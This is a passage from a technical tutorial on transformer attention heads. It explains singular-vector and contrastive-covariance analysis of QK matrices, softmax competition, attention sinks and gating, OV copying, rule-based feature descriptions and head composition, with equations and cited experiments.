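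Language affects the circuits less than the order of the names does. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by order, and by language only within each order. Circuits differed more between more distant languages, with a correlation of 0.88 when distance was measured by family relationship and 0.83 when it was measured by syntax. Results for Gemma-2 2B were similar. However, the correlations rest on only six pairs of languages, and Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive.

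### Why singular vectors should match features at all

Singular vectors are perpendicular by definition, and a head has at most 64 or 128 pairs of them, but features in superposition overlap and far outnumber those pairs. Every matrix, even a random one, has an SVD, so the decomposition alone is no evidence that its directions mean anything.

Suppose a head makes two matches, with strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

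$$W_{QK} = \alpha\, a_1 b_1^T + \beta\, a_2 b_2^T$$

The SVD returns exactly these pairs if the two query features are perpendicular to each other, the two key features are perpendicular to each other, and the strengths differ. If the features on each side overlap slightly, the singular vectors are still close to them. For example, with strengths of 3 and 2 and a cosine of 0.1 between the features on each side, the singular vectors are about 10° and 16° from the corresponding features.

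Two pairs with equal strengths are a bigger problem. If the features are exactly perpendicular, the SVD is no longer unique, and rotating both pairs together gives another valid answer. If the features overlap even slightly, the SVD is unique but wrong, because its singular vectors are the sum and the difference of the two features, about 45° from each.

Training might still produce features that the SVD can find. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) added an attention head to the toy model of superposition by Elhage, Hume and colleagues. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the first pair of singular vectors was aligned with these two features, which had become perpendicular to all the others.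 With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to match, all 20 pairs were aligned with singular vectors.

They attribute this to two pressures. The head must give the right pair a high score and everything else low scores, which pulls its singular vectors towards the features. The model also has to reconstruct its features, so the other features move away to reduce interference. For a single pair, they prove that the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features overlap only a little.

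In the 20-pair experiment, the target strengths fell from 26 to 7 in equal steps, so no two pairs had the same target strength. The model also had only one head. In a real model, many heads read the same features, and making a feature perpendicular to others for one head may not suit the other heads. When the toy head had to match more features than it had dimensions, some features shared singular vectors, though most singular vectors were still aligned.

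We can't check the alignment directly in a real model because we don't know its true features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella therefore tested it indirectly. If a head attends because of a few features, and these are aligned with singular vectors, only a few of the 64 terms in the score should be large. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to account for the attention of heads in the indirect-object circuit. The score became concentrated in fewer terms during training, and this concentration disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors.

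This control is the best evidence for the alignment in language models. The count of one to four is weaker evidence because it includes only the terms needed to reach the total. Since terms can be negative, a few large ones may reach the total while the others cancel out. Some heads also showed much less concentration. And the few directions that matter may not be individual features, since some singular vectors could align with a direction that many features share.

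Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained a mask over the singular directions of the attention and MLP matrices to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. Each task required only a small subset of the directions. They also found that a head other researchers had described as copying names combined several functions along different directions, some of which remained hard to interpret.

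The directions with the largest singular values don't always contribute most to a head's attention score. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that a few of these top directions account for most of the interaction in a vision transformer trained on labelled images. But in Pythia-160M, the largest contributions to a score often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. Such directions can contribute a lot if the vectors at the two positions have large components along them. Labelling only the top three directions, as Cho and colleagues do, could therefore miss what a head does on a given prompt.

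### The shape of trained QK matrices

*On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* (O'Desky, 2026) examines the QK matrices of 9,512 heads in 14 language models. Each matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, whose score stays the same when the query and key swap places, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign. In every head, exactly half of the symmetric part's nonzero eigenvalues were negative.

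O'Desky proves that this follows from building the matrix out of separate query and key weights, regardless of what the head has learned. Another researcher had suggested that a GPT-2 head suppresses repeated tokens because it has many negative eigenvalues. The size of those eigenvalues might explain the suppression, but their number can't. Positive eigenvalues dominate in 57% of the heads and negative ones in 14%, and the rest are roughly balanced. The check for concordance heads in the previous section is still valid because it uses the sum of the eigenvalues, which depends on their size.

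Between 76% and 99% of heads, depending on the model, are also more symmetric than random matrices. In a perfectly symmetric matrix, $u_m$ and $v_m$ are the same direction up to sign, so the head compares both tokens along the same direction. Pan and colleagues measured this property in vision transformers.

Trained matrices aren't close to rank one and generally use many dimensions, so we can't replace a head with its first pair of singular vectors, even if one pair accounts for most of a score on a particular prompt. By one summary of their shape, the matrices do resemble rank-one matrices, a resemblance that O'Desky can only partly explain.

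### Contrastive covariance

With singular vectors, we get the directions first and then have to work out what they mean. Lee and colleagues instead start with a variable they suspect a head compares, then look for the directions that represent it.

Suppose there are two hidden variables, such as colour and shape, which we write as vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$. They are independent and have mean zero. The head's query and key are

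$$q = Q_1 z_1 + Q_2 z_2, \qquad k = K_1 z_1' + K_2 z_2'$$

where $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are the values at the key position. The columns of $Q_1$ are the directions that represent the first variable in the query, and the other matrices work the same way.

For each query, we take a positive key with $z_1' = z_1$ and a negative key with a different $z_1'$. Both have the same randomly chosen $z_2'$. Now we average the matrix $qk^T$ over many examples, separately for positive and negative keys. Because the variables are independent with mean zero, the products of $z_1$ with $z_2'$ and of $z_2$ with $z_1'$ average to zero. This leaves

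$$\mathbb{E}[qk^T] = Q_1\, \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^T]\, K_1^T + Q_2\, \mathbb{E}[z_2 z_2'^T]\, K_2^T$$

The last term is the same for positive and negative keys, so it disappears when we subtract one average from the other:

$$\Delta C = Q_1 \Big( \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^T] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^T \mid z_1' \neq z_1] \Big) K_1^T$$

If $z_1$ consists of $r$ random signs, the first average is the identity matrix and the second is the identity times $-1/(2^r - 1)$. $\Delta C$ is then a multiple of $Q_1 K_1^T$, so its rank is $r$ if the head has enough dimensions. An SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the variable's query-side and key-side directions. Lee and colleagues estimate the rank by counting how many singular values they need to reach 99% of the sum of squares.

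The subtraction only works if the positive and negative keys differ in nothing else. For example, if all the positive keys were closer to the query, $\Delta C$ would also contain distance.

A large $\Delta C$ also doesn't prove that the head uses the variable. The trace of $qk^T$ is the dot product $q \cdot k$, so the trace of $\Delta C$ is the average difference in score between positive and negative keys, before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. This trace can be zero even if $\Delta C$ has high rank, because the query and the key may represent the variable in perpendicular directions. We need an intervention to show that the head uses the match.

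### When the variables fit and when they don't

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on the small single heads mentioned earlier. Each head had to find which of 16 positions matched a query on two variables and output the label stored there. If the two variables together needed no more dimensions than the head had, the method found the correct rank for both. In one case, the first variable consisted of three signs, and its eight possible values appeared as the corners of a cube.

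They then chose a wrong position and swapped its key's coordinates with those of the right one, but only within the directions they had found. Swapping the coordinates for both variables moved all the attention to the wrong position. Swapping within random directions of the same number moved much less. (This comparison becomes less useful as the variables fill up the head, because a random swap then replaces nearly the whole key.)

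When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, they overlapped, so the method no longer found the correct ranks. Most of these heads still solved the task, so we can't use good performance to check whether the estimated ranks are right.

Even when everything fitted, the heads often split a variable into its independent coordinates and matched each one separately. The method returns whatever variable the researcher defined, which may not be the unit the head uses.

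### Categories, order and word identity in language models

In Llama 3.1-8B, a category takes up one dimension of the comparison. Lee and colleagues measured this in the three heads that best picked out the requested items, using 2,000 prompts and contrasting items in the category with all others. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, $\Delta C$ had rank one each time.

This is partly due to the set-up. If every query asks for fruit, the query vectors are all similar, and $\Delta C$ is close to the average query times the difference between the average fruit key and the average other key. That product has rank one no matter how the head represents categories, so fruits could still differ from other items in several ways that matter to the head.

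The swaps are better evidence. Exchanging coordinates along the five category directions moved much of the attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, while exchanging them along five random directions moved far less. Some of the attention stayed where it was, so these heads must also use something besides these directions.

The second test gave a model a list of nine objects in boxes, then asked a question such as "Which box is the jam in?" The model could use the order of mention, retrieving the second box because the jam came second, or it could use the word itself, retrieving the box paired with "jam". Nine heads in Llama picked out the correct box at least 30% of the time.

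Each possibility needs its own contrast:

| Variable | Positive key | Negative keys | What stays the same | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | Box with the same place in the order as the queried object | Boxes in other places | The set of objects and the object in the question | 2 or 3 |
| Word identity | Box of the queried object | Box of the object named in a copy of the prompt with a different object | The rest of the prompt | 9 or 10 |

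These ranks are more informative than those for categories because the queries vary. Nine places in the order could span up to eight dimensions, but the heads use only two or three. For word identity, the rank stopped growing once the prompts contained enough different objects.

Swapping coordinates for either variable moved some of the attention to a wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it, so the heads combine both ways of finding the box. Swapping coordinates along the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The order directions also worked for objects that Lee and colleagues hadn't used to find them, which suggests that these directions represent order and not particular words. Lee and colleagues repeated the swaps for categories and boxes in Qwen 3-4B.

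The same directions can divide up a score. We project the query onto the order directions, then project what is left onto the word-identity directions, and keep the rest as a remainder $q_\perp$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_{\text{order}} \cdot k_j + q_{\text{word}} \cdot k_j + q_\perp \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

In an example from Lee and colleagues, word identity contributes more than order, though this may only be because it has more dimensions. The order part also raises the score of one wrong box, and the word part raises the score of another, which the attention pattern alone wouldn't reveal. Part of each score remains unexplained, but that part affects the attention only if it differs between the boxes. If the two sets of directions overlap, the part they share counts towards order because the order projection comes first.

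### Choosing between the methods

| | Singular vectors and ACC++ | Contrastive covariance | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What we need | The weights and one prompt | A suspected variable and thousands of controlled prompts | A trained dictionary for the layer |
| Main cost | Labelling the directions | Designing the prompts | Training the dictionary |
| Directions per head | At most the head dimension | As many as the variable needs | Thousands, and they can overlap |
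| What it can miss or mix up | Matches of similar strength or with overlapping features | Variables nobody thought of, and anything that varies along with the chosen one | Whatever is in the error terms |

Contrastive covariance is the best choice for answering a specific question, such as whether a head uses order or word identity, but we have to choose the question ourselves. It is the only one of the three methods that measures how many dimensions a variable takes up.

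An SVD is the easiest way to start on a head we know nothing about. It helps to look at the singular values before interpreting the directions. If two values are nearly equal, their individual singular vectors are unreliable, and it is safer to interpret the subspace they span as a whole. In a model with rotary position embeddings, we also have to apply the singular vectors to the position-dependent vectors from the section on writing a head as a sum, which makes the singular vectors harder to compare with residual stream features.

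SAEs are worth training for studying many heads, because a feature keeps its label in every head that reads from the same layer, whereas each head has its own singular vectors, which need new labels. We can also combine the methods, for example by finding the few singular directions that produce a score and then checking which SAE features at the two positions have large components along them. If no feature does, the head is probably using something that the dictionary lacks.

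## How positions compete and what the head writes

A pair term can be large and still have no effect on where a head attends. A position can also lose weight while its score stays the same, if another position has a higher score. A large weight matters only if that position holds something for the head to write.

### What softmax ignores

For a single query position, let $s_j$ be the score of key position $j$ and $p_j$ its weight. If we add the same number $c$ to every score, nothing changes:

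$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_k e^{s_k}} = p_j$$

Any term with the same value at every key position therefore cancels. We saw this with two of the bias terms, and it can also happen with features. Suppose a head matches "English text" with itself, and the whole prompt is in English. This match might come first in a list of pair terms, but it raises every score equally, so it doesn't change the attention.

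It helps to look at how much a term varies between positions. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace predictions back through a model by splitting scores into the contributions of earlier heads and MLPs. They rate each component by the standard deviation of its contributions over the key positions, which is zero for a component that adds the same amount everywhere. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, these ratings predicted what happened when they knocked components out. (ACC++ also ignores what a component adds to every score equally.)

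The ratio of a head's attention weights on two positions depends only on the difference between their scores, since $p_j / p_k = e^{s_j - s_k}$. To explain why a head attends more to one position than another, we can subtract one position's list of pair terms from the other's.

### A rival for the apple

In the earlier example, a query for a fruit gave the red apple a weight of 0.943. If we add a blue plum whose "fruit" feature has an activation of 1.5, its "fruit" term is 4.5.

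| Key position | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight without the plum | Weight with the plum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red apple | 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.943 | 0.265 |
| blue plum | 4.5 | 90.0 | | 0.719 |
| blue car | 0 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.008 |

The head copies colours, so its output changes from 0.94 of "red" and 0.03 of "blue" to 0.26 of "red" and 0.73 of "blue". The apple's pair terms are the same as before, so QK attribution for the apple alone would give the same list in both cases. The difference between the apple's list and the plum's explains the result. The apple is 1.5 behind on "fruit" and 0.5 ahead on "red", so its total score is 1 lower and it gets $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ times the plum's weight.

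Derivatives show how sensitive a weight is to small changes in its own score and in a rival's:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_j} = p_j(1 - p_j), \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_k} = -p_j\, p_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

Both come from applying the quotient rule to softmax. Without the plum, the apple's weight changes by 0.054 per unit of its own score. With the plum, the rate is 0.195, and raising the plum's score lowers the apple's weight at nearly the same rate, 0.190. The car's score hardly matters, because the car has almost no weight.

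The derivative of an attention weight with respect to its score is largest when the weight is one half and close to zero when the weight is near 0 or 1. Lowering a score by 1 reduces a weight of 0.5 to 0.27, but a weight of 0.99 only to 0.97. Removing an important term from a score can therefore have little effect in a head that has almost all its weight on one position.

### Attention sinks

In many heads, the strongest competitor for attention is a position with nothing relevant in it, called an attention sink. The sink is often the first token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a language model trained as a baseline, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. But in the translation model NLLB-200, *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds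 that the sinks are language tags and punctuation marks.

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks in language models and suggested that they result from softmax. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no position holds useful information, so the weight has to go somewhere it has little effect on the output. One head in Gemma 7B, for example, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text.

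*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this idea for a simple task. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. A model with one softmax attention layer that does this with almost no error must put nearly all its attention weight on the start token at every position without a trigger.

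The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head gives some fixed share of its weight to ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero. Their value vectors must then be close to zero. But the head computes the average at the trigger from those same values, so two different tokens would produce nearly the same output there. The weight therefore has to go to the start token, whose content the task doesn't use.

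With more layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one position. Ran-Milo also shows that a head can solve the task without a sink if it uses, instead of softmax, a function that sets negative scores to zero, because its weights then don't have to sum to one. Trained models behaved as predicted.

### How models build a sink

The theorem explains why a sink is useful, but not how a head gives one position a high score for nearly every query. In GPT-2 small, the high score comes from the bias term $b_Q^T W_K x_j$, which depends only on the key position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that this term is much larger at the first position than at any other. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, and the first MLP turns the vector for position 1 into one with extremely large values in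 three coordinates. In most heads of the later layers, the key matrix maps these coordinates to a direction that matches the query bias.

They tested this on 300 short texts, split equally between ordinary language, mathematics and code. They changed one part at a time and measured how much later tokens attended to the first position.

| Change | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
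| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Exchange the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Remove the three large coordinates from the keys | 0.367 |
| Remove three random coordinates from the keys | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the position rather than the token there. Setting the query biases to zero leaves almost half of the sink, so something besides those biases must contribute to it.

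Sinks must form differently in other models. Many have no query biases, and Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also appear in models without MLPs and in models without position encodings. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) trace the special status of the first position to the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself, so its value never mixes with those of other tokens.

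*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Llama and Qwen models use this. An early MLP adds a few very large values, called massive activations, to the vector at the first position. Normalisation then shrinks everything else in that vector to nearly zero, so the vector is almost identical in every prompt. Heads can learn to give this constant vector a high score. In the seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when they came first.

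Massive activations seem to be one way to make a sink, but not a requirement. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another experiment with the same outcome, in which researchers weakened the training signal passing through the values.

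Massive activations appear two layers before the attention sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026).

The size of the heads matters more. When Sun and colleagues raised the head dimension from 8 to 128, their measure of sinks rose from 4.1% to 46.0%. They think larger heads have more room to keep the sink's key separate from the other keys.

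A sink works as a threshold. If the first token scores 5 for every query, the red apple, which scores 3.5, gets only 18% of the weight, even without the plum. An account of such a head should therefore include what raises the sink's score and which matches are strong enough to exceed it.

### Designs without sinks

If heads use sinks to do nothing, a model with another way of doing nothing shouldn't need them. Qiu and colleagues multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the vector at the query position:

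$$h_i = g_i \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x_i}}$$

Here $w$ is a learned vector for each head. In a model with 15 billion parameters, these gates added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.79. A version with a separate gate for each entry of the head's output reached 5.76. Gating also reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

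Sun and colleagues found that the gate has to depend on the current state of the query position. Gates that depended only on the position or the token's embedding left strong sinks, and a single gate shared by all heads left weaker ones. This fits the idea that each head's output needs to be switched on or off separately for each query.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead add a learned number $z$ to the softmax, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains:

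$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{z} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

This amounts to an extra position with score $z$ and a value of zero. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) groups such learned biases with gates, because both give the model an explicit alternative to a sink. Other designs try to remove the cause of sinks by changing the softmax function or the training.

When a head has a gate, its attention pattern doesn't fully explain what it does, because the head may attend strongly to a word and then write almost nothing. With a learned $z$, terms that are the same at every key position no longer cancel. For example, if three positions and $z$ all have a score of 0, the positions together get 75% of the weight. Adding 3 to each position's score raises their share to 98%. A term that depends only on the query can therefore turn the whole head on or off.

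### What a position contributes

The head's output is a sum over key positions, so we can define the contribution of position $j$ to query position $i$ as its term in that sum:

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

As before, the dot product of the vector $c_{ij}$ with the direction of a token or feature measures how much $c_{ij}$ promotes that token or feature. The length of $c_{ij}$ is a rougher measure, because two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel.

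An attention weight alone is a poor measure of how much a position contributes, because the weight is multiplied by $W_{OV}\, x_j$, whose length varies between positions. Suppose a head puts 0.90 of its weight on the first token (the sink) and 0.08 on "marinated", but $W_{OV}\, x_j$ has a length of 0.1 at the first token and 5 at "marinated". The contributions then have lengths of 0.09 and 0.40, so "marinated" contributes over four times as much as the first token.

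A sink can also contribute a lot to a head's output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two rival views of sinks, as null positions for when no other position is relevant or as places where the model stores information to use later. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both kinds in the image model DINOv2. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position.

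The two kinds look alike in an attention map, but setting the value to zero changed little for the first kind and a lot for the second. However, the second kind wasn't necessarily passing on information about the image, since replacing its value with the same sink's value from another image had a fairly small effect.

When Fesser and colleagues added gates to an image model, null sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but sinks that broadcast something rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. This experiment doesn't show whether the same happens in gated language models.

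Inspecting attention weights can also fail to identify heads that do nothing. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding such heads in 14 language models. For each input, they selected heads and set their outputs to zero, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average, they could disable more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

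The length of a head's output, relative to other heads in its layer, was the best criterion for identifying inactive heads in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. A criterion based only on the first token's weight missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average. Some heads spread their attention over several tokens whose values are all close to zero, so they appear active but write almost nothing.

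When we care about what selection does, it also helps to subtract the average of $W_{OV}\, x_j$ over all key positions, as Chen and colleagues do at the first step of their method. Because ordinary weights sum to one, the head writes any part that all these vectors share no matter where it attends. The same applies to a value bias. The derivative of the output shows this as well:

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,\big(W_{OV}\, x_j - h_i\big)$$

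Raising a score moves the output towards what that position offers, and does nothing if the output already equals it.

Researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions long before they studied sinks. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed, mostly with recurrent networks, that quite different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year that this doesn't make the original weights meaningless, and that whether they explain a prediction depends on what we expect of an explanation. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), by Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, then proposed measuring the length of each weighted value vector. For a single head, this proposal settles much of the dispute. The weights correctly describe what the head selects, and the weighted value vectors show the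 immediate effect on its output, though neither shows what later layers do with that output.

### Copying and transforming

The OV matrix determines whether the head copies the features it reads or transforms them into others. A head copies feature $c$ if $d_c^T W_{OV}\, d_c$ is positive, which means that reading $c$ at one position adds $c$ at another. It transforms $c$ if the output points mainly along other features, as in the heads that turn "hot" into "cold".

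Elhage and colleagues developed a test for copying that needs only the weights. They studied models with one attention layer and no MLPs, where a head reads token embeddings and its output goes straight to the unembedding. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, the effect of each attended token on the logit of each output token is an entry of

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

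An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination $v$ of tokens for which $Mv = \lambda v$. If its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. It might consist of plural words with positive entries and singular words with negative ones, in which case each group promotes itself and suppresses the other. A convenient summary is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

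which is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive and around 0 if they balance out, as they tend to in a random matrix. With 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, but we don't have to compute them. The nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is a 64-by-64 matrix for a head with 64 dimensions.

By this kind of test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their models were mainly copying, which agreed with what they saw in the largest entries of the matrices. But positive eigenvalues only mean copying on average. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and

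$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, yet attending to the second token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the first token's by 3. This can happen because the eigenvectors don't have to be perpendicular. Copying is also hard to define exactly. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model predict pronouns and verb forms without repeating any word.

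Negative eigenvalues suggest that a head removes what it reads. Elhage and colleagues mention heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mainly to the current token. These heads may clear old information out of the residual stream to make room for new information.

### From two matrices to one rule

In a one-layer model, a head's behaviour can be described by three tokens: the one it attends to, the current one, and the one whose probability changes. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram. For example, in "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind".

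The QK matrix links the first token with the second, and the OV matrix links the first with the third, but nothing in the head links the second directly with the third. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such mistakes in trained models.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extend this from tokens to features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a head's output and try to explain when each of its features becomes active. Let $u$ be the direction that the autoencoder uses to detect one output feature. For a query feature $a$ and a key feature $c$, they define an attention score and a value score:

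$$\text{attn}(a,c) = d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_c, \qquad \text{val}(c) = u^T W_V\, d_c$$

Leaving out constants and errors, the activation of the output feature at position $i$ is

$$f_u(i) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij} \sum_c f_c(j)\, \text{val}(c)\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They look for three kinds of rules.

A skip-gram rule, $c \ldots a \to u$, applies if

$$\text{attn}(a,c) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{val}(c) > 0$$

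One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small becomes active at "then" when "If" came earlier. The key feature for "If" has a value score of 0.139, and its attention score with "then" is 0.132. Describing other features requires a list of such rules. For example, one becomes active at various words about driving, such as "cruise" or "sober", after words such as "vehicle" or "truck".

An absence rule, $c' \ldots a \not\to u$, describes a distractor $c'$ that interferes with a skip-gram rule:

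$$\text{attn}(a,c') > \text{attn}(a,c) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{val}(c') < 0$$

For example, another feature becomes active at "com" after "://", so it seems to mark the end of web addresses. But the feature stays off if "twitter" appears in the text. The attention score is 0.097 for "twitter" and 0.079 for "://", while the value score is only −0.007 for "twitter", compared with 0.119 for "://". So "twitter" suppresses the feature almost entirely by taking attention away from "://", as a sink would. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would miss this, because none of those texts contain "twitter".

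Counting rules arise when several positions share the attention. Suppose $n$ positions contain $c$ with score $s$, and $n'$ positions contain a distractor $c'$ with score $s'$. If all activations are 1 and nothing else contributes, the output feature is active when

$$n\, e^{s}\, \text{val}(c) + n'\, e^{s'}\, \text{val}(c') > 0$$

This depends on which of the two occurs more often, after accounting for their scores and values. A feature can also count a single word against a neutral background, much as the RASP program counted letters against a marker. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small that tends to activate more strongly when "games" occurs several times.

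### How well the rules work

To test skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on each head of GPT-2 small and sampled 100 features per head. For the inputs they used an existing autoencoder whose 24,576 features form about 600 million pairs. They reduced these to 10,000 candidates per output feature by taking the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. Then they ranked the candidates either by the product of the two scores or by how strongly each pair affected the output feature on a small set of texts.

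The rules had to predict whether a feature was active at a given token. The test included the texts on which the feature was most active and an equal number of random texts on which it was inactive. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of features well. The second ranking method found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but also produced more false positives. In later layers, the predictions were generally worse and needed more rules, which might be due to the input features as well as the heads.

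This test is fairly easy, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. Random texts rarely contain near misses, such as a web address with "twitter" in it, so a rule that is too broad scores almost as well as a precise one. Requiring a positive attention score is also a problem, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A pair with a score of 0.1 gets little attention if other pairs score much higher, and a pair with a negative score can still get the most attention if the others score lower.

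The paper's search for absence rules started with distractors in the weights. It gives three figures for the share of features with these rules: over a fourth in the abstract, over a third in the introduction, and a majority in the results. The first two seem to refer to the first layer. The appendix's breakdown by layer shows that absence rules become more common in higher layers, so the majority may refer to all layers together. The appendix also chooses each feature's main skip-gram rule slightly differently from the results section, which could account for some of the difference. All these figures come from the weights alone, so they are weak evidence that the distractors matter on real text.

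The distractor test is more convincing. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those examples on average. For features in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues then put one to four copies of the distractor's strongest token in front of texts that contained the pattern. The average activation fell further with each copy. This confirms that distractors suppress features in that layer, but the experiment would be harder in later layers, where a feature doesn't correspond to a single token.

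The method also assumes that the same key feature attracts the attention and produces the output, which isn't true of the head that attends to fruit and copies colours. In that head, "fruit" has a high attention score but a value score of zero. "Red" has a value score and a small positive attention score, so the method would find a rule that any earlier "red" leads to "red". It would find no rule for "blue", although the head writes mostly "blue" once the plum is present.

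## How later layers build on what a head wrote

Every later layer can read what a head adds to the residual stream. An MLP can use it at the same position, and a later head can use it to determine where to attend or what information to move. Elhage and colleagues use the term "composition" for a later head's use of an earlier head's output. Without composition, a model with two layers of heads and no MLPs would be a one-layer model with extra heads.

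### Queries, keys and values

Suppose head 1 is in an earlier layer than head 2. We can split the vector that head 2 reads at each position into what head 1 wrote there and the rest:

$$x_i = r_i + \sum_k A^{(1)}_{ik}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is the vector that head 1 read at position $k$, and $r_i$ is everything else at position $i$. If we put this into the formulas for head 2's score and output and multiply out, we get a term for each kind of composition. (As before, we hold normalisation fixed and leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.)

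| Composition through | Term | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | $\sum_k A^{(1)}_{ik}\; y_k^T\, (W_{OV}^{(1)})^T W_{QK}^{(2)}\, r_j$ | $(W_{OV}^{(1)})^T W_{QK}^{(2)}$ |
| Keys | $\sum_k A^{(1)}_{jk}\; r_i^T\, W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, y_k$ | $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ |
| Values | $\sum_j \sum_k A^{(2)}_{ij} A^{(1)}_{jk}\; W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, y_k$ | $W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ |

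Query and key composition change where head 2 attends. They also make its score between $i$ and $j$ depend on what head 1 read at a third position, $k$. This lets two layers do things that a single layer of pairwise comparisons can't.

Value composition changes only what head 2 carries. Both heads compute weighted sums, so together they act like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$, and its OV matrix is the product in the table. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that reads from two tokens back.

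To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues compare the size of the matrix product with the sizes of its factors. For keys, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

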